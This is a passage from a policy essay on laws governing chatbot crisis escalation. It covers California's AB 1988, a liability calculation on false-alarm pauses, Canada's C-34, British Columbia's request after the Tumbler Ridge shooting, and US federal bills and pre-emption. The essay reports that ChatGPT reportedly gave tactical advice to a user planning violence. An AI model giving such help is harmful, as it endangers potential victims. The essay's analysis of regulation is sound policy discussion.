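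Supporters can fairly answer that large operators already scan conversations and have people read some of the flagged ones. A law can limit this practice as well as expand it. AB 1988 kept personal information out of the annual reports and required operators to document every credible crisis expression they detected, but it set no deadline for deleting the records. A future bill should limit who can read these records and how long operators may keep them.

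### Lawsuits, fines and the case for less liability

Like SB 243, AB 1988 would have relied on private lawsuits for enforcement. CCIA warned of costly litigation. The Assembly's analysts could not estimate the cost to the courts because it would depend on the number of lawsuits, but they put the cost of running a courtroom at about $1,000 an hour.

Miers and Yeh's argument that fear of lawsuits makes firms overreact applies directly to this design. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs a company $5 in reviewer time, while a missed crisis costs it $1,000 on average in damages and legal fees, since most missed crises never lead to a lawsuit. If the company considered only its own costs, it would pause any user whose chance of being in crisis was above:

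5 ÷ (5 + 1,000) = 0.5%

At that threshold, almost all the pauses could be false alarms. The company's calculation leaves out the harm to users paused by mistake, who may feel rejected or stop confiding in anyone.

By the same calculation, a company with a complete liability shield would save money by never pausing anyone, because a missed crisis would cost it nothing. Concern for its reputation might still lead it to act, but only on cases that became public. The Raines sued in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced alerts to parents the next month. The timing makes it hard to argue that legal pressure only produces more hotline banners, though it doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change.

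A narrower shield would protect an operator that follows a tested protocol, records its decisions and fixes known faults. It should not protect a company that ignores its own reviewers or promises a human who isn't available. The operator would then gain nothing by interrupting people who are clearly not in danger.

C-34 comes closer to this approach. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's Bill C-34*, the bill creates no general right to sue platforms for online harms. Instead, the Commission can impose a penalty of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of the operator's gross global revenue, whichever is greater. Each day a violation continues counts as a new violation, and the most serious offences can lead to larger fines. An operator has a defence if it can show due diligence, meaning reasonable care.

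The Commission could act before anyone is hurt, and the threat of such a penalty would matter even to the largest companies. But families would depend on the regulator to act. C-34 itself would not give the Tumbler Ridge families a new way to sue OpenAI, although DLA Piper suggests that published safety plans could help plaintiffs bring class actions when an operator's measures prove inadequate.

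### British Columbia's request

After the September 2026 reports on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, British Columbia's attorney general asked for changes to the Criminal Code. The province can't make those changes itself because only the federal Parliament can make criminal law in Canada.

Criminal law could require an operator to report a threat, punish a company whose chatbot helps someone plan an attack, or both. A duty to report would have covered the decision OpenAI made in June 2025. An offence of helping to plan violence would cover the advice ChatGPT reportedly gave later on the second account. Lawmakers should treat the two measures separately, because a company could report every threat promptly and still have a chatbot that gives tactical advice.

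Canada has required internet services to report child sexual abuse material since 2011, which is a precedent for a duty to report threats. But software can identify many of those images by matching them against a database of known ones, while identifying a threat requires judgement about what the user meant. If companies could be prosecuted for a wrong judgement, they would have a strong reason to report every doubtful case to the police.

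Survivors of the shooting, who argue in their lawsuits that OpenAI should have called the police, could object that publishing criteria is not enough when reviewers have already read something alarming. Geist prefers to start with transparency and decide later whether it is enough. A compromise would require a report only when a human reviewer finds a serious threat against an identifiable person or place, with protection for honest mistakes. This rule might have missed Van Rootselaar in June 2025 if her conversations named no target, so it should also let operators report less specific dangers.

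### Bills in Congress and pre-emption

The main chatbot bills in the US Congress focus on children. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require operators to verify users' ages. It would also make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that encourages suicide or self-harm, with fines of up to $100,000. As introduced, it would not require a live responder or human review, so a minor who got past the age check would have no better route to a counsellor.

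The KIDS Act, a package of child-safety measures in the House of Representatives, takes its chatbot rules from the SAFE Bots Act of December 2025. That bill would require a chatbot to give minors crisis hotline details when they mention suicide, and to suggest a break after three hours. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill, focuses more on parents' control over children's accounts.

The most important question for an escalation pathway may be how far a federal law would override state laws on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Congress can set a minimum and let states require more, or set a single national rule and forbid states to add to it.

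The SAFE Bots Act, as introduced, would stop states from enforcing their own laws on the matters it covers. Companies would have one set of rules nationwide, which would especially help small operators. But a national rule that required only a hotline number could, at least for minors, displace stronger state duties such as Oregon's requirement for additional intervention after a referral and the direct connection to 988 in Adam's Law. States would also lose the chance to test different approaches.

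The wording of the federal law would determine how many state protections remain in force. A clause that overrides state laws "relating to" chatbots could remove protections for adults as well, even if the federal law protected only children. A clause that overrides only state rules that conflict with the federal law would leave most state laws in place, because an operator can usually show the federal hotline message and also do what the state requires.

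In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked Congress for a national framework that would pre-empt such laws, except those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so operators still have reason to prepare for the duties that begin in Washington, Oregon and Connecticut on 1 January 2027.

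Dana, an adult in Ohio, would gain little from a federal law that covered only minors. If that law also stopped states from regulating chatbots for adults, Ohio could not pass its own law to cover Dana.
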